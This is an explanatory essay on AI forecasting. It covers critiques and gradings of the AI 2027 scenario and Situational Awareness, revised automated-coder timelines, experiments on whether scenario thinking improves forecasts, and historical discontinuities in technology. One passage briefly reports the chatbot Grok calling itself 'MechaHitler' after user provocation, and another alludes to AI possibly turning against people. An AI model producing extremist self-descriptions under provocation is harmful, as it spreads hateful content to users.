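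The AI Futures Project replied in December 2025 with *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. It acknowledged several of the errors and paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. Fixing everything the two had pointed out, along with a few small problems the team found itself, moved the median date for a superhuman coder under Lifland's parameters from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. One bug that titotal found accounted for nine months of the change in the median.

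But the team defended the faster curve and thought they should have given it more weight. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which no finite number of doublings can reach. Long tasks also depend on the same general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that can do a 1,000-year task needs to learn little more to do a 2,000-year one.

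These arguments suggest that the curve must bend upwards eventually, but they don't show that it bends between 15 minutes and ten years, or by 10% at each doubling.

They also disagreed about whether anyone should act on such a model. titotal thought people shouldn't base life decisions on it. Lifland replied that people have to assume something. For example, anyone deciding whether to go to law school has to guess whether AI will do lawyers' work before the degree pays off. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response by another reader, praises titotal's technical work but calls his philosophical conclusion overconfident. The model was no help to someone whose plans depended on whether the date was 2027 or 2029, because fixing its errors moved the date by more than two years. But a government deciding whether to prepare at all could still use it, since 30% is a high chance of something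 so disruptive.

### Grading the 2025 chapters

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compares the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. For each numerical prediction, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario, where 100% means that progress was as fast as predicted. Their overall estimate was about 65%.

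| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The programming score had started at 72%, so it rose by 2.5 points instead of 13.

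The overall figure depends on how the authors weighted the predictions. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. When the authors averaged all 15, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. They preferred to average within each category first and then across categories, which lowered their grade to 58–66%. For example, if seven predictions about computing power are at 100% and one about research is at 17%, the average of the eight is 90%, but the average of the two categories is 59%. The authors reasonably argue that computing power deserves less weight because they are much less sure what a given amount of it can achieve.

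The authors estimated that AI's speedup of AI research had grown at only 17% of the pace they predicted. This figure confused the writer of Second Thoughts, and the authors explained that it did not mean AI was improving at 17% of the expected speed. They had lowered their estimate for early 2025, so by the end of the year the speedup had only reached about the level they had assumed at the start of their scenario.

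The faulty graph also affected this comparison. METR's time horizon was growing at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the original model that matched the story's dates, but at only 66% of the pace in the graph.

Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on pace. Companies sold AI agents as personal assistants in 2025, but few people used them. Coding agents became useful but remained unreliable. Some of these predictions were easy. In the story, OpenBrain trains its model to follow a written specification, and the authors admit that companies were already doing this when the story came out. A harder prediction was that chatbots would have no more public incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and the authors couldn't decide whether this counted, because users had partly provoked it.

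Other people's grades look more generous but aren't very different. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that everything the story had predicted for August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September, which put reality one month behind. The story began in April, so five months of predicted progress had taken six months, a pace of 83%. By spring 2026, an independent tracker of 53 predictions rated 27 as confirmed, ahead or on track, and four as behind. It listed another 13 as "emerging", and a stricter grader might have failed some of those. Its author also noted that dangerous abilities such as hacking were arriving earlier than in the story, while test scores and computing power mostly lagged.

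### Stretching the rest of the story

Lifland and Kokotajlo use the grade to adjust their forecast. If the story is roughly right but reality is slower, they lengthen the time from publication to each remaining event by the same factor. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. They then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

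This method assumes that one factor applies to the whole story. But the 2025 chapters mostly extend existing trends, whereas in the 2027 chapters AI speeds up its own development. A good grade for 2025 is evidence that the trend lines were sound, but almost no evidence about whether that feedback will be strong or whether the resulting AI will turn against people.

In a note added in July, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the February grade to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70–90%, depending on the measures and the averaging method. At 75%, AI would fully automate programming in mid-2027. Some of the increase may not reflect faster progress, because the authors had dropped several expired predictions from the grading, including their poor predictions of mid-2025 benchmark scores.

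### How 2026 compares with the story

The authors consider the chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", very accurate. They count the next, "China Wakes Up", as more of a miss. In that chapter China merges its AI projects and makes acquiring chips a priority, but by August the authors had seen no sign of the merger. The table compares the story, and the authors' figures for matching its pace, with the latest evidence.

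| Prediction for 2026 | Latest evidence |
|---|---|
| China consolidates its AI projects | No sign of it by August |
| Chinese models are about six months behind | About seven months on Epoch AI's index |
| The leading company is secure against criminal gangs and insiders | The authors doubt that OpenAI or Anthropic has reached this level |
| The leading company earns $55 billion a year by the end of 2026 | Anthropic earned $17 billion in the third quarter, or $68 billion a year |
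| The 80% time horizon reaches about three work weeks (120 hours) by the end of 2026 | Roughly 8 hours in November |
| AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026 | Perhaps 2.4 times in November |

The revenue figure comes from Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026). The last two rows point in opposite directions.

METR's November update put the 50% horizon at about a work week. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of that, it is about four doublings short of the 120-hour target, which would take more than a year at the current rate. This comparison is rough, and the target itself is uncertain. In the team's newer model, an AI with the story's speed would have a horizon of about a year by the end of 2026, rather than 120 hours (three work weeks).

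The scenario may underestimate the speed of AI research. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's heavily redacted study of Anthropic that AI was speeding up overall progress to 1.7 times its historical rate, which they describe as five months ahead of the scenario. If computing power and algorithms normally contribute equally to progress, and AI speeds up only the algorithms, software research would have to go 2.4 times as fast to produce that overall rate, since (1 + 2.4) ÷ 2 = 1.7.

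So in the same month, a reader could judge reality to be five months ahead of the story or more than a year behind it, a difference that a single overall pace doesn't show.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had contributed to the original timeline forecast, at first thought the scenario farfetched. A year later, its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) called the parallels between the plot and real events "unnerving". In the story, training an AI to program also makes it a good hacker. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws, and that this ability had emerged from general improvements in coding and reasoning. Anthropic gave access to only about 40 organisations, whereas in the story OpenBrain keeps a comparable model entirely to itself in January 2027.

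FutureSearch's political parallels are looser. In the story, the government sidelines individual "AI safety sympathizers" in May 2027. The US defence secretary designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February 2026 after the company refused to drop limits on how the military could use its models, and a judge blocked the designation. Both events involve suspicion of people who care about safety, but the leading company in the story works closely with the government, whereas Anthropic sued it. A long narrative contains so many events that a reader can nearly always find something similar in the news. FutureSearch acknowledges that it can't measure how many details were right, and it moved its median forecast for the arrival of superhuman coders by only a year, from 2032 to 2031.

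### A new model and moving dates

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the original model with the *AI Futures Model*, which put full automation of programming three to five years later than the original had. The date moved largely because the project expected AI to speed up research less before that point. The project defines this milestone, the "automated coder", as the moment when a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

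At first the new model relied on METR's time horizon. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues added estimates based on revenue and on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these figures, the excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

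The starting value for uplift is very uncertain. Kokotajlo regards 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible figure, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. With the other numbers unchanged, 1.04 gives spring 2030 and 4 gives September 2027. Kokotajlo was struck that the horizon, revenue and uplift methods all produced similar dates, and this made him more confident. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they said they might have unconsciously picked numbers that confirmed their views.

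The authors' median dates for an automated coder have changed a lot:

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the change in April to METR's time horizon growing faster than expected and to coding agents becoming much more useful and popular. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. With a doubling time of four months, that reduction alone brings the date forward by about six months.

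In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive before June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. Three months later, he and his colleagues all thought a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, would probably arrive in 2027. Their biggest reason was METR's study. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive in the group, their model had given less than a 4% chance that by November AI would be speeding up progress as much as METR estimated. Either an unlikely event happened, the model was wrong, or METR's estimate is too high. Lifland and his colleagues suspect the model is wrong and are looking for the error.

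Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He warns equally against plans that assume slow AI progress and plans that fail if nothing dramatic happens in 2027.

### How *Situational Awareness* has done

Aschenbrenner's essay has no official grading, but several readers have graded it themselves. After a year, Nathan Delisle found that effective compute had grown roughly as predicted, with individual models up to half an order of magnitude above or below the predicted trend. At Aschenbrenner's rate of growth, a gap of half an order of magnitude means a model arrived about six months early or late.

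A scorecard published two years after Aschenbrenner's forecast covered eight of its predictions. It rated three as on track, including the growth in effective compute and a huge rise in investment, which had grown even faster than he expected. It listed two as still open and two as too early to judge. It marked one as wrong, the prediction that freely downloadable models would fall far behind proprietary ones, because the best Chinese downloadable models were only three to six months behind. Some readers thought this grade was too harsh because the best models were still proprietary.

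Graders also disagreed about revenue. Aschenbrenner had expected a yearly rate of $100 billion by mid-2026. A review in March 2026 found $60 billion on the most generous count and called this his clearest miss. A commenter replied that being off by less than a factor of two, with months to go, wasn't bad. If that revenue was tripling every year, it would have reached $100 billion in less than six months, so the forecast would have been off by much less in time than the dollar gap suggests.

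Aschenbrenner and the *AI 2027* team both expected China's government to lead a national push for advanced AI, but graders of both texts found little sign of one. Their trend lines for computing power held up better. Scorecards may exaggerate how well such texts do, because graders often skip broad strategic claims, which are harder to grade than specific numbers. The March review and the two-year scorecard also relied heavily on Claude for research, so they may share its errors.

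### Is the detail worth having?

Adding details to a scenario makes it less likely to come true exactly as written, but doesn't make its central claim less likely. Suppose there is a 40% chance that AI automates AI research by 2028, and a 25% chance that China merges its AI projects if that happens. The chance of both is 10%, but the chance of automated research is still 40%. Lifland makes a similar distinction in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), saying that he and his coauthors aimed for the most likely big picture and filled in details that they knew were individually unlikely.

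Writing a scenario one step at a time can also make its final date far too early, even if each step looks reasonable. This is because a step can usually overrun by more than it can finish early. Suppose a project has ten stages, each of which will most likely take two months but could take much longer, so that the average is four. A writer who gives every stage its most likely length will have the project finish in 20 months, but the average total is 40. *AI 2027* may have this problem, since its authors wrote it period by period, though their separate models offered some check on the dates.

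*AI 2027* argues for detail mainly because writing it out makes forecasters notice questions they would otherwise miss. It compares the exercise to the US military's wargames about Taiwan, which are useful even though no real war would follow the script. The story's error about OpenBrain's lead illustrates this. A company can stop for half a year to make its AI safe and still be first if it is nine months ahead, but not if it is one month ahead. A forecast that gave only a date for superintelligence would have hidden the assumption about the lead. *AI 2027* stated it, so readers could see that it was wrong and ask what else in the story depended on it.

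Detail also helped critics find errors. The team had published its code and numbers, so titotal could find the bug. Lifland and Kokotajlo had named a score and a date for SWE-bench, so their forecast could be shown to be wrong. A vaguer text would have avoided both embarrassments, but readers would have learned less from it.

A scenario that follows a single path shows readers few alternatives. *AI 2027* splits only near the end, so both endings depend on the same fast progress. Its authors ran a contest to encourage other scenarios, and titotal wrote one called *Slopworld*, though he said it wasn't a forecast. *AI 2027* also gives no probabilities for most of its events. A reader can't tell from the text whether its authors gave China's consolidation a 70% or a 20% chance, and so can't work out how badly they misjudged it.

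## Experiments on whether scenario thinking improves forecasts

*Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019), published six years before *AI 2027*, reviewed research on what makes forecasts accurate. Kokotajlo described a method he called storytelling, which he thought was unpromising by itself. The forecaster thinks through a detailed account of the future, adjusts it to make it more plausible, and gives it a probability based on how plausible it seems.

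Philip Tetlock worked on two experiments that tested whether scenario thinking improves forecasts, and their results at first appear to conflict. Imagining scenarios made experts' forecasts worse in one experiment, while a short course in scenario thinking made volunteers' forecasts better in the other.

### Canada's break-up and Japan's economy

For his book *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts over almost 20 years. Most questions had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position. Collins recounts in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the experts barely beat someone who gave each outcome a one-in-three chance. The experts Tetlock classed as "foxes", who draw on many ideas and change their minds more readily, were more accurate than the "hedgehogs", who apply one big theory to everything.

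He then put some of the experts through scenario exercises about Japan's economy and the possible break-up of Canada. The Canadian exercise split the future into many branches that combined separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and different levels of hostility. The experts' probabilities for the basic outcomes had added up to 100% before the exercise, but the probabilities they gave the branches added up to 158% on average, and the foxes' to 209%.

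The foxes who specialised in the subject made the largest errors, according to the economics site Econlib. They probably knew enough to picture how each branch could come about, while the hedgehogs dismissed anything that didn't fit their theory. That habit usually made hedgehogs worse forecasters, but here it protected them from such errors. Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, similarly found that experts with strong theoretical commitments were more likely to reject the idea that history could easily have gone another way.

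Dividing every probability by 1.58 brings the total from 158% back to 100%, and exercises of this kind often end by asking people to make such an adjustment. But this didn't return the foxes to their original forecasts, because they had raised some probabilities more than others. The exercise had led people to give higher probabilities to events that then didn't happen. After the adjustment, the foxes were no more accurate than the hedgehogs.

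The loss of accuracy is weaker evidence than the inflated totals, because it depends on the outcomes for only two subjects. Quebec's voters rejected independence in 1995 by about one percentage point. If slightly more of them had voted yes, experts who had raised their estimate of a break-up might have looked more accurate. A total of 158% would still have been wrong, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can't add up to more than 100%.

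### How detail makes an event seem likelier

People usually give an event a higher probability when its description lists ways it could happen, which psychologists call the unpacking effect. In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) argue that this occurs because people judge the description of an event rather than the event itself. For example, "death in a traffic accident, by drowning, by electrocution or in any other accident" means the same as "accidental death", but the longer description reminds people of more ways to die.

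In one experiment, different groups of people estimated the percentage of married couples with no children, with one child, and so on up to nine. The groups' average answers added up to 199%, even though the most accurate people could win money.

Suppose an expert gives Canada an 80% chance of staying together and a 20% chance of breaking up. The expert then considers four separate ways that a break-up could begin:

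- The separatists narrowly win a referendum: 20%.
- A recession turns Quebec against the federal government: 15%.
- Talks on a new constitution collapse: 15%.
- A western province leaves first: 10%.

None of these figures looks outrageous, but they add up to 60%. With the 80% for staying together, the total is 140%. Dividing both figures by 1.4 gives a 57% chance of staying together and a 43% chance of breaking up. The expert's estimate of a break-up has more than doubled without any new evidence. If Canada then stays together, the expert's Brier score is 0.37 instead of 0.08.

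If the expert had also imagined several ways for Canada to stay together, and that probability had tripled too, the division would have cancelled the inflation. The harm therefore depends on which outcomes the scenarios describe. Tversky and Koehler found that people judge an event less likely when its alternatives are broken down into specific possibilities. A set of scenarios with four upheavals and one quiet future may therefore make readers expect an upheaval, regardless of the evidence.

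A study by Wisniewski and coauthors found that unpacking an event into examples lowered, rather than raised, estimates of its probability when the examples were atypical. Someone who reads "death from one of these rare diseases, or any other disease" may think mostly about the rare diseases and forget common ones such as heart disease. Scenario writers usually choose developments that readers will find believable, so their scenarios are more likely to inflate readers' probability estimates than to lower them.

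### Forty-five minutes of training

The second, much larger experiment took place in the first year of Mellers and colleagues' forecasting tournament, from September 2011 to April 2012. They randomly assigned volunteers to receive scenario training, probability training or no training. Each kind of training took about 45 minutes. Some volunteers worked alone, some worked alone but could see other people's forecasts, and some worked in teams. These groups began with 1,593 people. The researchers scored forecasts on 85 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012.

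The scenario module taught people to imagine new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. It also taught them to avoid predicting too much change and to avoid giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%, a mistake Tetlock's experts had made. The rival probability module taught people to start from base rates, average several estimates, beware of overconfidence and extrapolate trends for questions about continuous quantities.

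Both courses improved accuracy. Scenario training beat no training by a margin that would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand if the training had no effect. Probability training beat scenario training by a margin that would arise by chance about one time in 40 if the two were equally effective. The table gives average Brier scores (lower is better) for questions open for at least a month.

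| Group and time of forecast | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, first week | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Alone, middle two weeks | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Alone, last week | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Saw others' forecasts, first week | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Saw others' forecasts, middle two weeks | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Saw others' forecasts, last week | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
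| In a team, first week | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| In a team, middle two weeks | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| In a team, last week | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Averaged over the three groups, scenario training improved the score by 0.04 in the first week but by less than 0.01 later. Probability training improved it by about 0.06 in the first week and 0.04 in both later periods. Perhaps thinking of more possibilities is most useful before much news has arrived.

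These gains are small. On a yes-or-no question, raising the probability given to the right answer from 53% to 55% lowers the score from 0.44 to 0.41. Teamwork made a bigger difference by the last week, when untrained people scored 0.22 in teams and 0.31 alone.

The evidence that both courses helped is also stronger than the evidence about which helped more. The research team later analysed 384 first-year forecasters who had each answered more than 30 questions. In that group, scenario training improved scores by 11% and probability training by 10%, a negligible difference.

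Results from later years can't settle the matter, because the researchers merged the two modules and stopped testing scenario training separately. In the fourth year they asked trained forecasters which of the taught principles they had used for each forecast. Kokotajlo reports that only one principle, comparing the event with similar past cases, was significantly linked to better accuracy. Forecasters chose when to apply it, so they may have used it on easier questions.

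### Why the two results differ

The most obvious explanation is that the tournament's scenario module taught people to avoid incoherent probabilities, the error that the exercises on Canada and Japan produced.

The form of the questions probably helped too. Most tournament questions had only two outcomes, so giving one 30% meant giving the other 70%. Tversky and Koehler found that people's probabilities for two opposite outcomes add up to 100%, but that the totals exceed 100% when there are more than two. Tetlock's experts had to judge many branches at once. Tournament forecasters could also revise their answers as news came in, and they saw their own scores.

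This reconciles the results but doesn't show whether imagining futures improved the forecasts, because the tournament had no group that received the advice on probabilities without the scenarios. Imagining more futures may have helped, or the advice may have accounted for the whole improvement. Imagining futures could even have made the forecasts slightly worse, with the advice more than making up for it. The experiment supports teaching scenario thinking together with rules for keeping probabilities coherent, but not asking people to imagine a future in detail and then say how likely it feels.

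Tetlock still sees a use for stories, according to Kokotajlo, because one story can counteract another. People who feel sure that events had to turn out as they did can become less sure after imagining how they might have gone differently. A superforecaster told Kokotajlo that members of their online forums now commonly appoint a "red team" to look for arguments against the majority view.

### Months rather than decades

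Tournament questions stayed open for an average of 102 days. Kokotajlo notes that the organisers also chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. That makes sense in a contest, since nobody learns much from questions that everyone gets right, but it excludes unprecedented events and the improbable upheavals that scenario planners most want their clients to consider. He concludes that the research has no direct bearing on whether people can predict advanced AI, though he thinks its lessons about good reasoning would probably carry over.

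One question that did end in a surprise asked whether a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the share of past four-month periods with such a clash, and lowered their estimates as weeks passed without one. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams got an average Brier score of 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. A single question is little evidence about the effect of training, but forecasters who rely on base rates will usually do badly when something rare happens.

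Forecasting also gets much harder over longer periods. In Edge's *A Short Course in Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock said that superforecasters could predict events about 400 days ahead as accurately as ordinary forecasters could predict events 80 days ahead. The tournament had no questions about much longer periods. In his earlier studies, hardly anyone answered five-year questions much better than chance, and those who did were no more accurate than a simple extrapolation.

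Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored much older forecasts in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. In 1988 and 1997, experts had estimated the chances that national borders would change and that countries would acquire nuclear weapons. The researchers could not score all the answers until 2022. They chose these subjects because both change slowly, which gave the experts a fair chance. Accuracy fell faster with time on subjects where expertise had given no advantage even over shorter periods. Transformative AI would be a harder subject than either, since its development is fast and has no close precedent.

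### Effects on confidence and decisions

Scenario planners aim to improve decisions rather than forecasts, but researchers have seldom tested whether they succeed. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) searched the literature and found only three experiments on how scenarios affect managers' judgement, all with students as participants.

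Two of the three studies measured confidence, with opposite results. Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, asked business students for ranges around their forecasts of quantities such as a company's market share. They became less confident after using scenarios, giving wider ranges. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) asked psychology students to forecast quantities such as Chicago's murder rate over five decades. Those who read scenarios became more confident than a control group. Schoemaker's students knew more about the topics they were forecasting, which may explain the difference, but his study also had no control group.

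Schoemaker suggests that scenarios use one bias to offset another. A detailed story seems more likely than it should, which can help people whose overconfidence makes their ranges too narrow. If so, the same effect that made the foxes' forecasts worse could improve the hedgehogs' forecasts. Tetlock's exercises offer little support for this, because Collins reports that they did not make the hedgehogs more open-minded.

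The third experiment dealt with framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently, for example as a 90% chance of survival instead of a 10% chance of death. In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, Meissner and Wulf (2013) found that scenario planning reduced this bias among 252 graduate management students. It also improved the quality of their decisions more than traditional planning tools did. But Phadnis and colleagues point out that the students rated their own decisions, and people who have worked through an elaborate method may simply feel that they decided well.

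Phadnis and colleagues ran studies with transport executives and government planners, who were advising American agencies on investments for the next 30 years. At an ocean port, experts judged 15 possible investments before and after a day of working with scenarios. They changed 69% of their judgements, but their average confidence only rose from 0.811 to 0.814. At a federal agency, 27 experts chose between funding specific projects and keeping some freedom to decide later. The share of answers for the least flexible option fell from 65% to 50%.

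Scenario planners hope to encourage flexibility, and the participants were experienced people giving advice that the agencies intended to use. But the studies had no control group. Some experts might have changed their answers simply because they answered the same questions twice or had spent a day discussing transport with their peers.

The port study also suggests a risk in using only one scenario. Each expert spent the morning working with one randomly assigned scenario. When experts changed their minds about an investment their group considered useful in its scenario, 63% of the changes favoured the investment, compared with 47% of changes overall. When the group considered the investment wasteful, 69% of the changes went against it. This result is partly circular, because the same experts' votes decided what counted as useful, but it is still a reason for caution about single-path scenarios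 such as *AI 2027*.

None of these studies followed the decisions to see how they turned out. That would be hard to do, because many other things affect a 30-year investment and companies rarely publish how they plan. Phadnis and colleagues cite a 2001 study which found that firms using scenarios grew faster and were more profitable, but this may be because successful firms have more money to spend on planning.

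A business simulation avoids some of these problems, because every player faces the same market and the results arrive within hours. In the game described in *Overcoming strategic persistence*, a strategy that had worked stopped working, and players had to switch to a new one to succeed. Imagining several scenarios helped them switch, mainly by making them believe in the new strategy. The effect depended on how well they had been doing before. Because the game rewarded switching, the experiment couldn't test whether the same exercise would also persuade people to abandon a strategy that was still working.

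## Sudden change: how common it is and which method catches it

Forecasting tournaments cover few upheavals, so they can't show how often technology changes suddenly. The fullest attempt to count such changes is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) by AI Impacts, a small research group that kept updating it until 2020.

AI Impacts measured each jump by how many years early it came. Suppose a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two a year, and an invention now takes it to 800. The extra 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump came 95 years early. AI Impacts called a jump "large" if it came 100 or more years early, and "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that no plausible continuation of it would have reached the new point.

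| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Soviet R-7 missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | about 500 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by a man-made object | 227 |
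| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 |

Of the 38 trends that AI Impacts studied, 20 had a jump of at least ten years and 15 had a large one. Twelve, or 32%, had a jump that was both large and robust.

These figures are too high for technology in general, because the researchers went looking for jumps. They describe their result as a loose upper bound. According to AI Impacts (2019), they gathered about ninety suggestions, many from questions they posted on Facebook and Quora, and searched Google Images for graphs showing abrupt changes. They never finished checking about fifty of the suggestions. Discover reported that the researchers also offered $50 to $500 for good examples.

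The average trend had a 0.1% chance of a large, robust jump in any year, or about 1% over a decade. If fifty such trends were independent, the chance of at least one such jump in a decade would be 39% (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). Measures of AI tend to rise together, so the chance would be lower for fifty of them.

Narrow measures jumped more often than broad ones. The 16 trends that measured one feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years' progress, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. This suggests that a single AI skill is more likely to jump than an index that averages many skills.

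Two of the trends, chess programs and image recognition, were about AI, and neither had a jump equal to ten years of progress. But ten years is a very high threshold for such a fast-moving field. If the length of task that AI can do doubles every seven months, ten years of progress would take it from one hour to about 70 years of full-time work. A two-year jump could ruin a government's plans without appearing in AI Impacts' count.

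### Jumps

Forecasters can't predict a sudden jump in a trend by extrapolating that trend, but they can sometimes predict it by extrapolating a different one. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) gives the example of the R-7 missile, which cut the time to deliver a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it has to travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at all. Rockets were improving faster than planes, and anyone who had plotted rockets separately could have seen that the delivery time would drop suddenly once rockets had the range.

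The transatlantic speed record jumped in 1919, when a plane first crossed the ocean at about four times the speed of the best liner. The Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft could already fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly what the fastest liner averaged in 1909, but it couldn't cross an ocean. Planes therefore improved for 16 years without affecting the record. Similarly, improvements in an AI agent that is still slightly too unreliable to finish a job won't show in a count of finished jobs.

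Other jumps depended on people's decisions. After the first transatlantic cable failed in 1858, eight years passed before a second one worked, mostly because few people would pay for it. Grace thinks that one persistent fundraiser, Cyrus Field, may have brought the cable forward by years. Extrapolating from ship speeds would not have helped a planner in 1858 anticipate the cable. The planner could have written one scenario with a working cable and one without, but these would not have given a date.

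### Changes of slope

A change of slope takes time to detect because measurements are noisy. Suppose a quantity that doubled every seven months starts doubling every four. After t months, it is t/4 − t/7, or about 0.11t, doublings above the old trend. If a single measurement can be wrong by a factor of two, or one doubling, the gap doesn't exceed the possible error for about nine months. A forecaster who wants several points above the old trend has to wait longer.

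A jump can be an early warning of faster progress. Fifteen of AI Impacts' trends had a sharp change in slope, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. After the jump in 1987, for example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, and there are clear exceptions. After the Egyptians' burst of pyramid building, nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

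AI progress has sped up since 2024, and researchers noticed late. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that its capabilities index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Epoch didn't introduce the index until October 2025, so nobody could have used it to detect the change for the first 18 months. Growth in METR's time horizon also sped up, by 40%. The best estimate of when that happened is October 2024, six months after the change in Epoch's index.

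The cause is also uncertain. Many people credit reasoning models. When Epoch AI compared them with other models, it found a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep. But *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* dates the faster growth to February or March 2024, months before OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September, and several non-reasoning models also fit the faster trend. Epoch also found no speed-up on WeirdML, a coding test that gives models five attempts and no outside tools, though it had only a year of earlier data for comparison. Developers may have sped up progress only on the kinds of task they train models for.

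Even specialists find it hard to choose between two trends. In January, Cotra started from the long-run trend, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and forecast 24 in case the recent, faster trend was real. Within weeks she raised her forecast to more than 100. Judging by METR's November figure, 24 hours was too low, and more than 100 will prove too high unless there is a large jump in the last weeks of the year.

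A scenario planner can write one scenario for each slope the trend might take, without waiting for data. This protects an organisation from relying entirely on the old trend, but the planner still needs the same noisy measurements as everyone else to tell which scenario is under way.

### Unprecedented events

When something has never happened, forecasters have no series to extend. They sometimes use a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace instead: if an event has not occurred in n years, its chance of occurring next year is 1 ÷ (n + 2). The answer depends on when the counting starts. For the chance, as of the start of 2026, that an AI would settle a famous open conjecture that year, the rule gives 1 in 72, or about 1%, if we count from 1956, when AI research got its name. It gives 1 in 5 if we count from ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

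A writer can describe a sudden change decades before it happens. In a 1914 novel, H. G. Wells described a war in the 1950s fought with "atomic bombs" that each exploded for weeks. Trend extrapolation would not have predicted nuclear weapons, because chemical explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half the strength of TNT to twice its strength, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. But a general who read Wells in 1914 would not have known whether to expect atomic bombs in five years, in fifty or never.

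### Do AI abilities appear suddenly?

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues listed 137 "emergent" abilities, meaning abilities that smaller models lacked, larger ones had, and nobody could have predicted by extending a scaling law. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reviews the long argument that followed. One early example of an emergent ability was three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Over the same range, the models' error in predicting text (their loss) fell smoothly.

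Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jumps came from pass-or-fail marking. A four-digit answer is correct only if every digit is. If a model's chance of getting each digit right rises steadily from 30% to 60% to 90%, its chance of a fully correct answer goes from 1% to 13% to 66%. When the researchers gave partial credit, the arithmetic of OpenAI's GPT-3 models improved smoothly.

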